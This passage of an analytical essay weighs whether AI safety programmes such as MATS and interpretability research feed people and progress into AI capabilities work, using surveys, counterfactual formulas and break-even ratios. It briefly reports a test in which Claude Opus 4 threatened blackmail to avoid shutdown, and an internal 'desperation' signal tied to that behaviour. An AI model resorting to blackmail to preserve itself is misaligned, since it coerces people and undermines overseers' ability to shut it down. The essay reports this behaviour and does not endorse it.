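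MATS's long-run career data are less reassuring. Its staff have summarised them as eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. If 80% work in safety, about 10% work in capabilities, roughly seven times the 1.4% in the 2024 survey. Some alumni may have moved into capabilities work later in their careers, or the survey may have missed those already there. Either way, 10% is probably the better working figure, because it depends less on who chose to reply.

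The 2025 alumni survey looks more alarming than either, mostly because its categories overlap. Participation was voluntary, and 123 alumni took part. MATS's analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort, and its percentages add up to about 101 people affiliated with an AI safety organisation and about 86 with a frontier lab. At least 81 people must therefore be in both groups, as an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind could be. The lab figure also seems too high for MATS as a whole. By MATS's own count, a little over 200 of its more than 450 researchers worked at a long list of places that included government institutes and non-profits as well as the labs. The survey is therefore good evidence that MATS alumni have close links with frontier labs, but almost no evidence of how many do capabilities research there.

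Some people leave research to start companies. Kidd knew of two start-ups, Mechanize and Calaveras, that grew out of the AI safety community and sell training data for reinforcement learning, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. His critic expected many more such companies within a year or two because the business had only recently become profitable. Two founders who supply several labs could matter more than ten graduates who join one, but a survey that counts people would not show this.

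People also move in the other direction. One MATS alumnus had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought staying would have made them a better engineer. Tom Henighan was first author of a 2020 OpenAI study on scaling laws, which is capabilities research by most standards, and then of a 2023 Anthropic interpretability study on how small networks memorise their training data. Individual careers like these cannot establish which direction is more common.

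### Interpretability recruits and safety recruits

Nearly all of these figures describe safety programmes as a whole. The evidence on interpretability in particular is mostly about its popularity with newcomers. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, which had 63 fellows, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability research. MATS then decided to reduce the field's dominance, and by January 2026 interpretability made up 26% of the programme, according to Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Nine of 26 ARENA participants in 2026 named interpretability as their favourite part of the course, more than chose any other topic.

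Interpretability can be popular among new researchers without being what drew them into AI. MATS said in 2023 that its fellows generally came from communities already concerned about AI safety, and it advertised mainly through those communities. ARENA also advertises through fairly narrow channels. Someone may decide to work on AI because she fears what it could do, join a programme, and only then choose interpretability because it is interesting or because a good mentor has a place. Without interpretability, she might have joined the same programme and worked on something else. In that case, concern about safety brought her into AI, and interpretability only influenced what she worked on once she was there.

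The overall rates limit how far interpretability fellows can differ from the others. Suppose half of all fellows worked on interpretability and 10% of all fellows ended up in capabilities. If everyone in that 10% came from interpretability, the rate among interpretability fellows would be 20%. If interpretability fellows were only 26% of the total, the rate could be as high as about 38%. The true figure is probably much closer to the average, but there are reasons to expect some difference. Interpretability researchers work directly with models' weights and activations, and that experience is more useful to a pretraining team than a background in AI policy or the theory of agents. One participant in the 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research said that anybody trying to build very powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire the field's leading researchers.

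Demand for interpretability specialists may be changing. One participant in the 2026 ARENA course asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, because the industry's priorities were shifting. People who trained for the ambitious version of the field may find fewer jobs in it. Some will move to other safety research, and others could take their engineering skills to whichever team is hiring.

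### Would they have worked on AI anyway?

The third premise, that these people would not otherwise have been in capabilities work, is the weakest part of the argument and has the least evidence. Kidd wrote for MATS in 2023 that most of its fellows would have ended up working in AI or machine learning anyway, in reply to the charge that such programmes bring people into AI who then speed it up. The typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors mostly chose people already involved in AI.

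This is a good reply to the worry that MATS draws people into AI from unrelated fields. But Kidd was inferring from people's backgrounds and had an interest in the answer, and "working in AI" is a broad category. A physicist who uses machine learning to sort telescope images works in AI in this sense but has no effect on the next language model. Kidd's reply removes the worry only if the fellows who later joined capabilities teams would have joined such teams anyway, and about as soon.

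A few months later MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing that season if the programme had not existed. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% would have done such research with a mentor. About 21% would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes. So MATS diverted a minority of its fellows from industry, and only some of those would have been making AI models more capable. But the question covered only one winter. Most of the students could not have joined a pretraining team that season, though they might well have done so after graduating.

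Individual answers support both sides. One fellow said they would probably have taken an industry job as a research engineer at an AI lab, but admitted this may not have been realistic. An alumnus in the 2024 survey wrote that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research at all, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. The second case would support the argument for spillover if that person later moved to capabilities.

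Newer recruits may fit Kidd's description less well. ARENA's 2026 participants included people with expertise in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and many were academics hoping to leave university research for AI safety. Some would have moved into AI eventually, given how much money and attention it attracts, but it seems less likely that most were headed for a frontier lab.

This reply is in some tension with another of Kidd's, in which he explained that MATS emphasises accelerating researchers over converting them, partly because it takes a long time to produce one. If fellows were already heading for safety research, MATS diverts few people from capabilities work, whereas if they were heading for ordinary machine-learning jobs, it diverts many but is also converting them. The answers from the winter 2023–24 cohort suggest that MATS has fellows of both kinds. But if the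 programme mainly speeds up people who were already heading for safety research, it cannot also be credited with diverting every fellow from capabilities work.

Acceleration can do harm too, if a fellowship gets someone onto a pretraining team a year early.

The size of the effect depends on two shares. Let *p* be the share of entrants who end up in capabilities work and *q* the share who would have been there without the programme. For 100 entrants, the change in the number of capabilities researchers is

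100(*p* − *q*)

MATS's career data suggest that about 10% of its alumni work on capabilities. If 5% would have done so without the programme, it has added five capabilities researchers per hundred alumni, and if 20% would have, it has removed ten. We know that 21% would have been at technology companies, but nobody asked how many of them would have worked on more capable models. If half would have, the programme's net effect is about zero. So even if 45 or so MATS alumni work on capabilities, the programme may have added nobody to capabilities research on balance, or it may have added dozens.

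Applicants who narrowly missed a place could serve as a comparison group. They resemble the weakest of those who got in, so their careers would give some idea of what fellows would have done without the programme. Kidd has also considered the case for admitting part of a cohort by lottery, which would make the comparison fairer. With only 120 fellows, and perhaps a dozen in capabilities work, even a good experiment might not detect a difference in how many do that work.

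Rejected applicants are also part of the talent channel, perhaps a large part. Kidd has written that the best option for many of them may be a PhD in computer science or a job at a regular technology company to build their skills. More than 2,000 applicants did not get a place in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and many had presumably spent months learning to program neural networks in the hope of getting in. If even one in 50 went on to capabilities research because of this preparation, that would be about 40 people, nearly as many as the 45 or so MATS alumni who may work on capabilities. The one-in-50 rate is made up, and alumni surveys would not reveal the true rate because they leave out rejected applicants.

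The argument that interpretability diverts people from capabilities research fits academics better than students. In the same 2023 debate, an academic at the University of Melbourne said that the people able to do mechanistic interpretability overlap heavily with those able to do capabilities research, and that the academics among them will publish something either way. Colleagues in the department were producing many papers for the main machine-learning conferences. If some of them switched to interpretability out of interest or for prestige, they would write fewer capabilities papers. The academic therefore favoured recruiting professors and their students aggressively.

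When an established professor switches to interpretability, the counterfactual is unusually clear, because her publication list shows what she would probably have kept working on. The benefit of the switch is less clear. The Melbourne academic expected converts to gravitate towards research useful for both safety and capabilities, so some of the diverted effort would still advance capabilities directly. Many ordinary conference papers also do little for the strongest models, so losing a few would not slow those models' progress much. If the professor now trains her students in interpretability, some will take that training to frontier labs, but her former students were probably going to the same labs with training in computer vision. The switch therefore changes what her students know when they arrive more than how many arrive.

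Even when interpretability is the whole reason someone joined a capabilities team, she adds only the difference between her work and that of the person the team would otherwise have hired. MATS fellows are probably better than the average applicant. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% three years later, according to Kidd's comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*. But frontier labs offer some of the best-paid jobs in the world and can choose from many strong candidates, so one recruit usually adds far less than her whole output. A few exceptional researchers would be much harder to replace, and they could account for most of the harm from this channel, if there is any.

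### An interpretability researcher who improves the product

An interpretability researcher at a frontier lab may help improve its models without ever changing teams. Anthropic's repair of the language fault in Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. Suppose a researcher spends 40 weeks of the year studying how a model represents its goals, and five weeks tracing faults like that one for the product team. If engineers would have needed 15 weeks to find the same faults without her methods, she has saved the company ten weeks of work.

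Those ten weeks count as direct spillover because the work came from an interpretability method. Her whole year should not count as capabilities research just because a frontier lab pays her salary.

Her alternative career matters more than any of this. Let *q* now be the probability that, without interpretability, she would have spent all 45 weeks on capabilities work. Her repairs free the engineers for 15 weeks of other work. If her weeks and theirs are equally productive, the expected change in capabilities work is

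15 − 45*q*

which is zero when *q* is one third. If she had a one in two chance of joining a pretraining team, her move into interpretability cost capabilities research 7.5 weeks in the year, even though she improved the product. If the chance was one in ten, it gained 10.5 weeks. The calculation assumes that the pretraining team would not have replaced her. If it would have, the first number stays at 15 and the second shrinks, so the case for spillover gets stronger.

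The surveys would classify her inconsistently. She would have described her work as alignment in MATS's 2024 questionnaire, and the 2025 analysis would count her under both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. Neither would record the ten weeks. Yet the alumnus who combined alignment with pretraining, perhaps in a job similar to hers, chose the capabilities category.

Kidd himself draws the categories even more loosely. "All safety work is capabilities work," he told The Cognitive Revolution, giving the example of training on human feedback, which researchers developed to steer models and which also made them useful enough to sell. He is right that the two are hard to separate in their effects. But if every safety researcher is a capabilities researcher, then it is true by definition that some interpretability recruits end up in capabilities, and knowing this doesn't help us judge whether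 a particular recruit made AI progress faster. The distinction remains usable if we classify a researcher by the main effect of her work. Spending five weeks of a year on repairs does not make her a capabilities researcher, but spending 30 weeks probably would, whatever her team is called. More researchers will probably fall near the boundary as the interpretability teams at the large labs turn to problems with immediate uses.

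## How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

A training programme that sends some people into capabilities work may still be worth running if it also produces enough safety researchers. The number needed depends on the *break-even ratio*, which is how many added capabilities researchers it would take to cancel the good done by one added safety researcher. If the ratio is 10, a programme does net good as long as it adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the published figures are guesses, mostly by people who run these programmes or sympathise with them.

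### The published guesses

In his 2023 defence of MATS, Kidd guessed that one additional typical fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which he considered pointless, and because safety has more easy discoveries left. He also thought it very unlikely that a cohort produced even one to five capabilities researchers. On his figures, five capabilities researchers would offset the work of at most one safety researcher.

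In a 2026 forum comment, a writer who calls MATS graduates "our alumni" gave a much higher estimate of about 100 capabilities researchers offset by each safety researcher. The writer allowed that 10 "isn't crazy" but did not explain either number. MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, so the programme does net harm only if each safety researcher offsets less than one eighth of a capabilities researcher. Kidd's lowest guess is 40 times that threshold.

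In an older forum discussion, mostly about university groups, one participant guessed that efforts to build the safety field add about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, with a range of 10 to 50. The same person separately suggested that the break-even ratio is above 10. Another participant thought even one in ten was too optimistic, and knew people who had come in through safety programmes and taken capabilities jobs because they could not find safety jobs or did not want them. The later MATS figure of eight to one gives the second participant some support, but it describes where alumni work, whereas the first participant was trying to allow for people who would have worked on AI anyway.

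### Where a figure like 10 could come from

Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, *W*, measured in researcher-years, and that the outcome depends on how much safety research is complete by then. With *C* capabilities researchers and *S* safety researchers, the time left is *W*/*C* years, and the safety work done in that time is

*S* × *W*/*C*

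One more safety researcher raises this total by a fraction 1/*S*, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about 1/*C*. In this model, one safety researcher therefore offsets about *C*/*S* capabilities researchers, which is the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers in the workforce.

A defender of MATS illustrated the idea with an invented example in which a programme adds 500 people to a pool of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 500 to a pool of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work remain, the amount of safety research done before that work is complete rises from 10,000 researcher-years to about 14,300.

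But the time left falls from 10 years to about 9.5. Whether that matters depends on how well extra people can substitute for extra time. Some research has to happen in sequence, because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one is finished. More safety researchers also will not make governments write laws faster. Garrett Baker made this objection to a different calculation of Kidd's, using the software engineers' joke that nine pregnant women cannot produce a baby in a month. If safety is mainly short of time, the break-even ratio is lower than *C*/*S*.

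The invented 1,000 is also out of date. Kidd has since estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 people work full-time on safety. If there were still 10,000 capabilities researchers, the model would give a ratio between 2.5 and 5. A ratio of 100 would require at least 200,000 capabilities researchers, or a typical capabilities researcher who contributes much less than the average one. The second possibility is close to Kidd's remark about image generation. If a small minority produce most of the progress and a typical researcher contributes a twentieth of the average, a ratio of 5 becomes 100.

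### From ratios to headcounts

To find out how many capabilities researchers a programme adds, we need three numbers. Of *N* entrants, a share *p* ends up in capabilities work. Let *q* now be the counterfactual share of that group, meaning those who would not otherwise be there (the reverse of its meaning in the earlier calculations). The rest stay in safety, and a share *d* of them would otherwise have done capabilities work. The change in the number of capabilities researchers is

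*N*[*pq* − (1 − *p*)*d*]

The first term is the people the programme added to capabilities research, and the second is the people it diverted. The two cancel when *d* = *pq*/(1 − *p*). At eight to one, *p* is 1/9, so this simplifies to *d* = *q*/8. If *q* is 0.2, the programme breaks even when *d* is 0.025.

With 450 entrants, for example, 50 would be in capabilities and 400 in safety. If a fifth of the 50 are there because of the programme, it has added ten capabilities researchers. If ten of the 400 would otherwise have done capabilities work, the net change in capabilities researchers is zero. If 40 would have, the programme has reduced their number by 30.

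The table shows the value of *d* at which a programme neither adds nor removes capabilities researchers.

| Share who end up in capabilities (*p*) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 11% (eight to one) | 2.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimates that 2% of alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs. The 20% rate for interpretability fellows is hypothetical, based on the assumption that they make up nearly all of the people who leave for capabilities work.

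Only *p* is based on career data, and estimates of it range from 1.4% to 11%. The values of *q* are guesses. A low value fits Kidd's belief that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, but nobody has asked the alumni in capabilities jobs whether they would have ended up there without the programme. The best evidence on *d* is indirect. About 21% of one MATS cohort said they would otherwise have been at technology companies, and if one in eight of them would have been making models more capable, *d* would be about 2.6%. That seems plausible, so a programme like MATS may well have slightly slowed capabilities research, judging by headcount alone. But fellows who had been heading for capabilities work are probably the most likely to return to it, which would make *d* lower among those who stay in safety.

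MATS influences these numbers through what it pays. It tries to deter applicants who are mainly after money. Kidd writes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 programme, after finding that 85% of alumni would accept the lower rate. A low stipend should reduce *p*. It should also reduce *d*, because the people with the best industry offers are the ones MATS could have diverted.

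The programme can add capabilities researchers and still do good overall. Let *B* be the break-even ratio and *s* the share of alumni in safety who would not otherwise be doing safety research. The good outweighs the harm when

*B*(1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*d* > *pq*

or, at eight to one, when *Bs* + *d* > *q*/8. Take the most pessimistic values for the people involved: everyone in capabilities is there because of the programme (*q* = 1), and it diverted nobody (*d* = 0). With Kidd's lower guess of 5 for *B*, the programme still does good if *s* is above 2.5%, that is, if it created one safety researcher for every 40 alumni in safety jobs. Sceptics therefore have little to gain by disputing the career data. Their better arguments are about what these people's work is worth.

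### Exceptional people

The published guesses are about typical researchers, but the total harm depends on the average contribution. Suppose that of 50 recruits to capabilities, 49 contribute one unit of progress each and one contributes 200. The typical recruit then contributes one unit, but the average is about five, so a break-even ratio of 10 based on the typical recruit falls to about 2 when based on the average.

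A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit, described an unintended result of this kind in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. The recruiter helped at workshops between 2018 and 2020, where the participant most clearly affected arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. For this person *q* is probably close to 1. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that people who change careers after a short conversation may also be easily confused about which work helps.

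Safety research has exceptional people too. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. A single organisation like that could outweigh many ordinary careers.

The extremes don't necessarily cancel out. A commenter on Kidd's essay argued that investors can back risky founders because they can lose no more than they put in, whereas an organisation founded to make AI safer can do unlimited harm. Kidd replied that a small organisation would struggle to do much harm when so much of the economy is already pushing capabilities forward. He made an exception for anyone who starts a new frontier AI company.

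### Whether the founding of the big labs counts

That exception may already have happened three times, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all had founders who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. A critic in the same discussion called them the central examples of founders in AI safety, while Kidd preferred to name groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo. If the labs belong in the calculation, their effect is far larger than that of all training programme graduates combined. One forum commenter argued in 2026 that if the labs are included, the effort to build a safety community has probably been strongly harmful to date, but was unsure whether to include them.

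The usual reply is that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same community worked on the problem for years before it was popular, for largely altruistic reasons, and people now use its ideas when deciding what to do about AI. This is fair, but it does not show that the benefits are larger. One person who made the argument still found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

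Another reply, from a grantmaker who funds such programmes, is that the labs did not bring AI forward by much, and that without the safety community the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. Kidd made a related claim about training on human feedback, the safety technique that helped make ChatGPT useful. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a delay of a year or two would have allowed little extra safety research because the field was so small. If he is right, a year of delay would allow more safety research now that the field has thousands of people, so each added capabilities researcher means more lost safety work than before.

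The grantmaker also expected future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones might have, since AI now attracts vast resources from people with no interest in safety. This point is more useful for judging a programme today, because three companies founded when few people took advanced AI seriously are poor evidence about the effect of one more graduate in 2026.

These cases are even weaker evidence about interpretability. DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded before the field became prominent. Anthropic has a closer link to it, because the interpretability researcher Chris Olah was among its founders, but some of its other founders had built large language models at OpenAI and did not need interpretability to bring them into AI.

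### Safety researchers who advance capabilities

The headcount formula counts safety researchers as contributing nothing to capabilities. Suppose instead that each of the 400 alumni in safety contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, and would have contributed nothing without the programme. Together they would amount to 40 extra capabilities researchers, four times the ten who changed sides. Some of that contribution would be direct technical leaks, which an estimate of the talent channel should leave out.

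Job titles do not show how large this contribution is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores on popular machine-learning benchmarks correlate closely with model scale, which suggests that most of them measure the same general ability. A researcher who raises a score on a "safety" benchmark may therefore only have made the model more capable. A critic of Kidd's essay gave the example of a start-up that sells a training exercise in which a model navigates Wikipedia. The start-up could advertise the exercise as a way to reduce false statements, but the critic thought it simply improved capabilities.

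Kidd estimates that 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. A hostile classification would count all of them as capabilities researchers, which would change the split from 80% in safety and 10% in capabilities to 58% and 32%. The ratio would fall from eight to one to less than two to one, but the programme would still come out well ahead if one safety researcher offsets five capabilities researchers.

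The break-even ratio is low if safety research does very little good. The same critic doubted that the world would have made any less progress on safety if the people doing applied safety work at the labs had never worked there, and considered Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. On that view, the ratio for such researchers is close to zero, or below zero if their work makes the labs look safer than they are. Kidd replied that the work at Anthropic was worth more than nothing, which is consistent with a wide range of ratios. In the discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one participant expected some people's safety work to be harmful on balance, but noted that everyone disagrees about whose.

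The ratio would be higher if capabilities research also helped safety research. Kidd argues that research on AI debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge, became possible only once models could debate competently. But few safety papers seem to need the latest models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* classifies 7.3% of the most-cited quarter of safety papers as dependent on frontier models, and finds that the share among all safety papers fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. One more capabilities researcher at a frontier lab therefore probably does little for safety research.

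### When AI does the research

These calculations assume that progress depends on the number of people, but AI agents now do some of the work. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. Some teams at frontier labs reported that their way of working had changed completely in three years, and teams were moving towards using agents that build entire software features on their own.

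AI's effect on the break-even ratio depends on whether it multiplies people's work or replaces it. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, as before, the ratio is 10. If AI helps only the capabilities side and makes each researcher there ten times as productive, a new recruit is also ten times as productive and still adds one ten-thousandth to the total, so the ratio stays at 10. If AI systems on that side instead do the work of 90,000 additional researchers by themselves, a recruit adds only one part in 100,000, and the ratio rises to 100. Engineers who get more done by directing AI agents fit the first case, while agents that carried out whole research projects by themselves would be closer to the second.

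If safety gets the same help, the ratio falls back to 10. According to one forecast on an alignment forum, most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities work gives clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. During that gap, an additional person would matter more in safety than in capabilities, provided AI had mostly replaced capabilities researchers rather than multiplied their output.

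Junior researchers may become less valuable in both safety and capabilities work. MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it and leave someone else to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and were already short of senior people to supervise them.

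Safety jobs for beginners are already scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on June 17, 2026, and judged 6% of them, or about four, accessible to people early in their careers. Organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so this count may understate how hard it is for beginners to get hired. The shortage could raise *p*, since people who have learned to train models but cannot find safety work may take other jobs in the AI industry. But the industry also needs fewer beginners, and the frontier labs fill many engineering roles from within.

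Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that AI research will proceed without human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that benefit from high expectations. If they are roughly right, a student who starts an interpretability course in 2027 and needs two years to become useful will have little time to do either good or harm as a researcher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar point about outreach to students, which is worth much less if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045.

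A short career could still matter if others can build on the work it leaves unfinished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand unfinished safety research on to AI systems doing research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. Kidd once used similar reasoning to estimate how many safety researchers the world needs. He assumed that making advanced AI safe would take as much work as the Apollo programme (810,000 researcher-years), that AI would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive, and that about three years would be available. Dividing 810,000 by 30 and then by 3 gives 9,000 people, well over twice the present field. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, called the calculation too wacky to be very informative, partly because its assumptions came from forecasts that he thought were inconsistent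 with each other. But if each person could direct that much work, a single recruit would matter a great deal, whether they joined safety or capabilities research.

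## Publicity, prestige and teaching

Interpretability can also influence people who never work on it. A news story about scientists looking inside an AI may lead a teenager to study computer science. A lab's interpretability research may persuade an engineer to work there, and a well-illustrated essay may teach a student how neural networks work. If any of them later builds stronger models, attention to interpretability has contributed to capabilities progress. Each route depends on several assumptions, some much weaker than others.

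### Public fascination

Public fascination with interpretability can speed up AI only if results reach people outside the field, make them keener on AI in general, and so bring in workers, customers or money that would not have come anyway. The last condition is the weakest, because AI products already attract so much attention.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who opened the April 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research, considered hype a minor risk. They accepted that the inner workings of neural networks can get people excited about AI, as each new GPT model does. But they thought interpretability produced much less hype than other work, and that some of it might even cause diversion.

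They gave no figures, and another of their points supports the opposite view. They wrote that most people who work on machine learning do not care about alignment, so a finding that reaches a large audience mostly reaches people who care more about capabilities. But those people are already in the field, so hype can change what they work on but cannot bring them in. For this audience, diversion is therefore about as plausible as acceleration.

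Hobbhahn and Chan also noted that a few hits get most of the attention. They cited Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Academics shared the research widely after a Twitter thread about it went viral. The small readership of a typical interpretability paper is therefore a poor guide to the field's total publicity.

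Golden Gate Claude was probably the field's biggest popular success. In 2024, Anthropic identified millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). When the researchers amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant. This was evidence that the feature influenced the model's answers and did not merely accompany the topic. Anthropic then let the public use the altered model for a couple of days. If someone asked how its day was, it might reply that it felt relaxed and expansive, like the arches of the bridge.

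In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei calls the release "half a joke". Fridman thought people had quickly fallen in love with the model and already missed it, and Amodei said the change had somehow made it seem more human than any other version. Interpretability can therefore appeal to people who will never read a paper. But the model charmed them by being worse at its job, so it was an unusual way to publicize the growing power of AI.

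In that conversation, Amodei and Fridman spent little more than a minute on the bridge, though Amodei left the details of interpretability to his colleague Chris Olah. They then talked for about 15 minutes about Claude's successive versions, including how the company names them and when the next would arrive. No interpretability result has had an effect comparable to that of ChatGPT, which *Generative AI in the Real World*, O'Reilly's podcast for people who build with AI, credits with putting AI on everyone's agenda in 2023.

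### The Cammarata essay

Cammarata's essay of October 15, 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is an example of a burst of publicity now that the field is better known. It re-examines a neuron in an early image-recognition network that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped things. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

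Cammarata applied the same approach to GPT-2 XL, an old language model with 307,200 neurons. At OpenAI in 2023, he interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

The sample is large enough, since its margin of error is only about four percentage points. But the two percentages come from different tools and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. *I Can See Everything* makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with the roughly 90% that Cammarata reports for a newer model. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still seemed to him to mix meanings, and he called the work "not a significant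 update to the big picture of interpretability".

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, but has left the details to a companion paper.

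The essay made the news despite these doubts. Besides the Indian and British coverage, Exame reported on it in Brazil two days after publication, and Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* presented it to Spanish readers. This coverage shows that editors in several countries expected their readers to be interested, but not how many people read the articles or acted on them.

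The articles mostly treat the essay as news about fear and control. Xataka's headline attributes the fear of AI to our inability to understand it, and Exame's offers hope of controlling the technology's risks. This coverage only weakly supports the premise that such publicity makes people keener on building AI, though the publicity might do so indirectly by making AI seem less frightening. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the news was so good that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom. IBTimes UK points out that some arguments for oversight weaken if networks are easier to read than people thought.

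Reassurance of this kind could speed up capabilities research without attracting new workers, if it made companies or governments less willing to slow down. Hobbhahn and Chan did not consider this effect, and it may matter more than excitement does. The effect was probably small for the Cammarata essay, because the press reported the doubts along with the claims, as when the Hindustan Times called the work a mere glimmer of light.

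Mystery can attract attention too. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that the AI industry builds myths around the idea that nobody knows how its models work. His main example is a test in which Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail an engineer or accept being shut down, and threatened blackmail in 84% of its responses. If mystery fascinates people, interpretability results that explain such behaviour in dull mathematical terms should make AI less exciting, but some results make the story more dramatic. In one blackmail experiment, Anthropic's researchers found a signal in Claude that they associated with desperation. It rose sharply as the model's deadline approached, and strengthening it made blackmail more likely.

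The history of the field is also evidence that public interest in AI does not depend on interpretability. *The Story So Far*, the opening part of the Astral Codex Ten essay on interpretability techniques, describes high spirits after the breakthroughs of 2023, then confusion and misery in 2024 and 2025, when the methods disappointed. Public interest in AI kept growing through those two years. If interpretability had been an important source of that interest, the disappointment should have had a noticeable effect on it.

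### Prestige as a recruiting tool

A second argument is that interpretability helps labs hire. It holds only if talented people admire the research, if this makes them more willing to work for a lab that does it, and if some of them then do capabilities work they would not have done elsewhere. Again the last premise is the weakest, because a lab with an attractive reputation mostly hires people who would otherwise have worked for its competitors.

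Suppose a lab hires 100 people for its capabilities teams, and 20 of them chose it over other employers because of its safety research. If 18 of those 20 would otherwise have done the same work at a rival, the lab's reputation has added two people to capabilities research. The other 18 affect which company is ahead, and perhaps how hard the companies race, but not how many people do this work. Interpretability accounts for only part of this increase, because a reputation for safety also rests on other things. These numbers are invented, and the result would be quite different if many of the recruits refused on principle to work at any other AI company.

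At least one lab head uses interpretability to argue that his company can be trusted. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability as a sign of its commitment to its principles. He called Olah the founder of the field and said the research had no commercial value for about the first four years. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei shares Anthropic's interpretability research openly and wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems.

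This is good evidence that interpretability helps Anthropic's image, or at least that Amodei expects it to. It doesn't show that the research is insincere, or that anyone joined a pretraining team because of it. Amodei would probably say that such recruits hardly matter to the pace of AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes AI progress as inexorable and says that people can change only how it happens, such as the order in which things are built. That belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but if it is true, the attention channel is unimportant.

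*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a forum post by plex, takes a more suspicious view of the labs. It begins with the space race, which at its peak took 4.4% of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex wonders how much thinking of their work as exploration added to the scientists' enthusiasm. Similarly, interpretability researchers may believe they are making AI safe while they build tools that labs use to find inefficiencies in their models. According to plex, commercial incentives steer idealistic people towards safety work that also improves products, and newcomers then imitate colleagues who have money, confidence and many peers.

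Plex's claim is about which research the labs want, not about their image. It fits awkwardly with Amodei's remark about four years without commercial value, since a company looking for product improvements would not usually wait that long. But Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice, and a company can pay for research in the hope of a later benefit. One participant in the April 2023 debate suspected that this hope was part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently turned towards work with practical uses, as plex would have predicted, but Anthropic said it did so to help safety work sooner.

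In his reflections on the post, plex mentions other explanations commenters gave for interpretability's popularity: it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and labs can easily judge its quality because it resembles what they already do well. Both would make interpretability useful for hiring, but neither plex nor these commenters offered data on who gets hired.

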